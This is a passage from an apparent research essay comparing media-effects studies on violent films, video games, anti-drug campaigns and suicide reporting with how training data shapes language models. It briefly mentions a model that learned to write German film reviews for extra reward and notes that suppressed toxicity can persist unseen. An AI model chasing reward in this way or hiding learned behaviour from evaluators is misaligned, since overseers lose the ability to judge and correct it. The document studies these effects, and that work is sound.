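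The children who saw no consequence imitated the attacker about as much as those who saw the attacker praised. Galanaki and Malafantis take this to mean that children conclude aggression is acceptable when nobody objects to it. If readers also treat silence as approval, a strictly neutral account of racist abuse might do less good than one that explains what is wrong with it. The comparison is loose, though, because a film of an unpunished attack still demonstrates the behavior, while an encyclopedia article on racism usually demonstrates very little.

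### The dispute over violent media

Bandura's studies contributed to a long debate about whether violent television and games make people aggressive. If they do, we might expect harmful text to make its readers worse, and perhaps models trained on it too. Most of the recent research is about video games.

In *Violent Video Game Effects on Aggression, Empathy, and Prosocial Behavior in Eastern and Western Countries*, Anderson, Shibuya and colleagues (2010) combined results from more than 130,000 participants. In the studies they judged best, the correlation between violent games and aggressive behaviour was 0.21 in experiments, 0.26 in surveys and 0.20 in studies that followed people over time. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

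Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) looked only at studies that followed young people over time and measured physical aggression, such as hitting someone at school. Their *Metaanalysis of the Relationship between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression over Time* covered 24 studies with over 17,000 participants. After adjusting for participants' initial aggression, they found a standardised effect of about 0.11, which fell to about 0.08 when they also adjusted for other differences between participants.

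Ferguson (2015) reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children?*, a review of 101 studies of children and adolescents. He estimated the correlation with aggression at 0.06 and considered it too small to matter. In *Violent Video Game Engagement Is Not Associated with Adolescents' Aggressive Behaviour*, Przybylski and Weinstein (2019) surveyed about 1,000 British teenagers aged 14 and 15 and their parents or other carers. They announced their hypotheses and methods in advance, used official age ratings to decide which games were violent, and asked the carers how aggressive the teenagers had been. They found no link between playing violent games and aggression.

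The estimates differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. Prescott and colleagues' lower figure is 0.08, and Ferguson's is 0.06. If violent game play and aggression both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.06 means that about 52% of the half of children who play violent games most are more aggressive than the median child. With a correlation of 0.2, it would be about 56%. People who believe in the effect argue that even a small effect can add up over millions of players and many years. Ferguson considers effects this small practically meaningless and possibly the result of flawed methods.

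Other disagreements are about methods. Laboratory researchers often measure aggression by how loud a blast of noise participants choose for an opponent, or how much hot sauce they give someone who dislikes it, neither of which is much like starting a fight. Boys play more violent games than girls and are more often physically aggressive, so a survey that doesn't adjust for sex will show a correlation even if the games have no effect. Journals also tend to prefer positive results. Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder (2017) reanalysed Anderson and colleagues' data in *Overstated Evidence for Short-Term Effects of Violent Games on Affect and Behavior*, and concluded that the effect in experiments was very small after correcting for this preference.

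On this evidence, violent games probably have little or no effect on aggression, and a claim of a large effect would be hard to defend. This offers little reassurance about language models trained on violent text, because training data affects them far more strongly than games affect players. Gehman and colleagues, for example, made GPT-2 far more toxic simply by training it further on toxic documents. A child who plays a violent game for an hour is still shaped mostly by family, friends and temperament, while a model has little besides the rest of its training data to counteract the violent text.

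Aggressive children may choose violent games, which makes it hard for researchers to tell whether the games cause aggression. Researchers also can't repeat a childhood with different games. Model developers avoid both problems because they choose the training data and, with enough money, can train a model again with one thing changed. Where such experiments exist, they are far better evidence about models than any study of games.

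### Showing consequences

The National Television Violence Study, which American researchers carried out in the mid-1990s, focused more on how programmes portray violence than on how much of it they contain. The researchers used earlier experiments to list features that seemed to make a violent scene more or less harmful to viewers. An attractive attacker and a justified motive raise the risk of imitation, while punishment and visible suffering lower it. The list agrees well with Bandura's 1965 result.

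The researchers then coded thousands of programmes. In the first year, attackers went unpunished in 73% of violent scenes. Only 16% of violent programmes showed any long-term consequences, and 4% had a strong anti-violence theme. These figures describe what was on television but don't measure its effect on viewers. The case for showing consequences still depends on the earlier experiments, most of which measured attitudes or mild behaviour shortly after a film.

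Part of the same project tested warnings and found that boys of about 10 to 14 were more attracted to a programme when it came with a content advisory, presumably because it sounded forbidden. As far as anyone knows, language models don't have this curiosity, so warnings in training data may not backfire in the same way, but warnings in a model's output can still make material more attractive to teenage readers.

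### A campaign that may have backfired

Anti-drug advertisements resemble reframed text more closely than violent films do, because they mention harmful behavior only to discourage it. Between 1998 and 2004, US Congress provided nearly $1 billion for the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign. Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues (2008) evaluated the campaign in *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on Youths*, using four rounds of interviews with a national sample of young people.

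The campaign reached its audience. About 94% of the young people recalled seeing anti-drug messages at least monthly, and on average they saw two or three television advertisements a week. Most analyses found no effect on their attitudes to marijuana or their use of it, but a few suggested harm. Those who had seen more of the advertising in one round were slightly less determined to avoid marijuana by the next, and those who had seen more of it in the third round were somewhat more likely to have started using marijuana by the fourth. The second result was barely statistically significant, and with so many analyses, a few could suggest harm by chance. Young people who saw more advertisements may also have differed from the others in ways the researchers didn't measure. It is therefore safer to conclude that the campaign didn't help than that it caused harm.

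Hornik and colleagues suggested that constant warnings about drugs may have given young people the impression that drug use was common. Seeing so many anti-drug advertisements could have led them to infer that many of their friends were taking drugs.

A similar effect could occur in a language model without rebelliousness or peer pressure, because pretraining teaches a model how often things occur in text. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 pages about an invented town mention that some residents sing a racist chant. A rewriter then edits 200 harmless pages to say that some residents sing the chant and that it is wrong. The trained model will probably condemn the chant, but it will also be more likely to mention it when a tourist asks what the town is like. This is a reason to rewrite harmful pages without adding warnings to harmless ones, which would tend to happen if a classifier with many false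 alarms chose the pages.

### Reporting on suicide

Newspapers have to write about suicide, and a careless story can lead vulnerable readers to take their own lives. Editors therefore face a problem very close to that of language model developers. The evidence on suicide coverage is also more direct than the evidence on games, because researchers have measured deaths, whereas the game studies mostly rely on questionnaires and noise-blast tests.

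*Role of Media Reports in Completed and Prevented Suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues, 2010) compared the content of 497 Austrian newspaper articles with changes in the number of suicides around the time of publication. Repeated coverage of the same suicide was associated with more suicides. Articles about people who had considered suicide but coped with the crisis were associated with fewer. The researchers called this the Papageno effect, after the character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is talked out of killing himself.

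The Austrian study could only report associations, because the articles were not randomly assigned to regions. Later randomised trials provide some support. A 2022 review of them by Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues found that stories of hope and recovery slightly reduced suicidal thoughts in vulnerable people. The trials were too small to measure an effect on deaths.

A story about someone who recovered also reports a different event from a story about someone who died, so the two differ in more than tone. The Austrian results are therefore better evidence for choosing different stories than for retelling the same one more gently. In training data, the nearest equivalent is how Maini and colleagues replaced their worst pages with dialogues in which someone declines a harmful request.

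Details about how a person died seem to do harm of their own. In *Association between Suicide Reporting in the Media and Suicide*, Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020) combined earlier studies and found that suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. Imitation of the celebrity may explain part of this rise, and the studies can't fully separate it from the effect of information about the method.

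The World Health Organization's advice to journalists on covering suicide treats framing and detail separately. It asks them to avoid sensational language, include stories of coping and say where readers can find help. It also asks them to leave out the method and the location. A compassionate article that describes the method in detail follows the advice on framing but breaks the advice on detail, and its compassion doesn't make up for that. Rewriting a dangerous page of training data in a caring voice leaves the same problem unless the developer also deletes the technical content.

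### Where the comparison breaks down

The children in Bandura's experiment could look away from the attack, and they were not scored on how well they predicted it. In pretraining, a language model has to predict every word it is given, including the insults, and is adjusted towards the right answer each time. This is in some ways closer to an older theory that Bandura rejected. In *Social Learning and Imitation* (1941), Miller and Dollard held that people learn by imitation only if they perform the behaviour themselves and are rewarded for matching the example. That was a poor account of the children, who learned the attack by watching it, but it is a fair description of pretraining.

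For the same reason, the order of events affects children and language models differently. In the 1965 film, the punishment came after the attack and still discouraged the children from imitating it, because they saw the whole film before they reached the doll. A condemnation that follows an abusive post doesn't change how a language model learns the post itself.

The children also had motives before the experiment began. They wanted the toys, disliked being frustrated and probably feared being told off. The film with the bully deterred them because they could imagine being hit with the magazine themselves. A model starts pretraining with no such motives, and nothing happens to it when a character in a story goes to prison. Learning that stories about fraud often end in prison may help it write a convincing crime novel, but gives it no reason to avoid fraud. Later training can supply something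 like an incentive, as it did for the model that learned to write film reviews in German for extra reward. Even then, descriptions mostly changed a model's own behavior when they were about AI systems.

If models resembled children, training on safe pages first and introducing difficult subjects later should generally work best. Sam and colleagues found that this order worked best only with some ways of generating text. Parents wait to tell a four-year-old about lynching partly because the child may have nightmares. There is no comparable reason to wait with a model, so the best time to introduce a subject depends on how training works.

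### What still applies to language models

The distinction between acquiring a behaviour and performing it applies despite these differences, because it doesn't depend on why a behaviour stays hidden. The children held back because they expected trouble, and preference training had suppressed GPT-2's toxicity without removing it. In both cases, an observer who saw only the restrained behaviour would have underestimated what had been learned. Tests of models trained on reframed text should therefore include an equivalent of the juice and stickers offered to the children, such as prompts and fine-tuning designed to bring out whatever the model can do.

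By contrast, developers shouldn't expect reading about punishment to deter a model. If an account of a fraudster's trial makes a model less likely to write scams, that is probably because it gives the model a judge's or reporter's voice to imitate. A calm explanation of how the victim lost her savings may therefore work just as well as a report of a long prison sentence.

The advice on suicide reporting applies most directly to language models, because it concerns a text's effect on readers, whoever or whatever wrote it. A chatbot answering someone in distress is much like a newspaper with one vulnerable reader. Training on text about people who coped may make a compassionate answer more likely, but that answer can still include details an editor would have cut if the model has also learned them.
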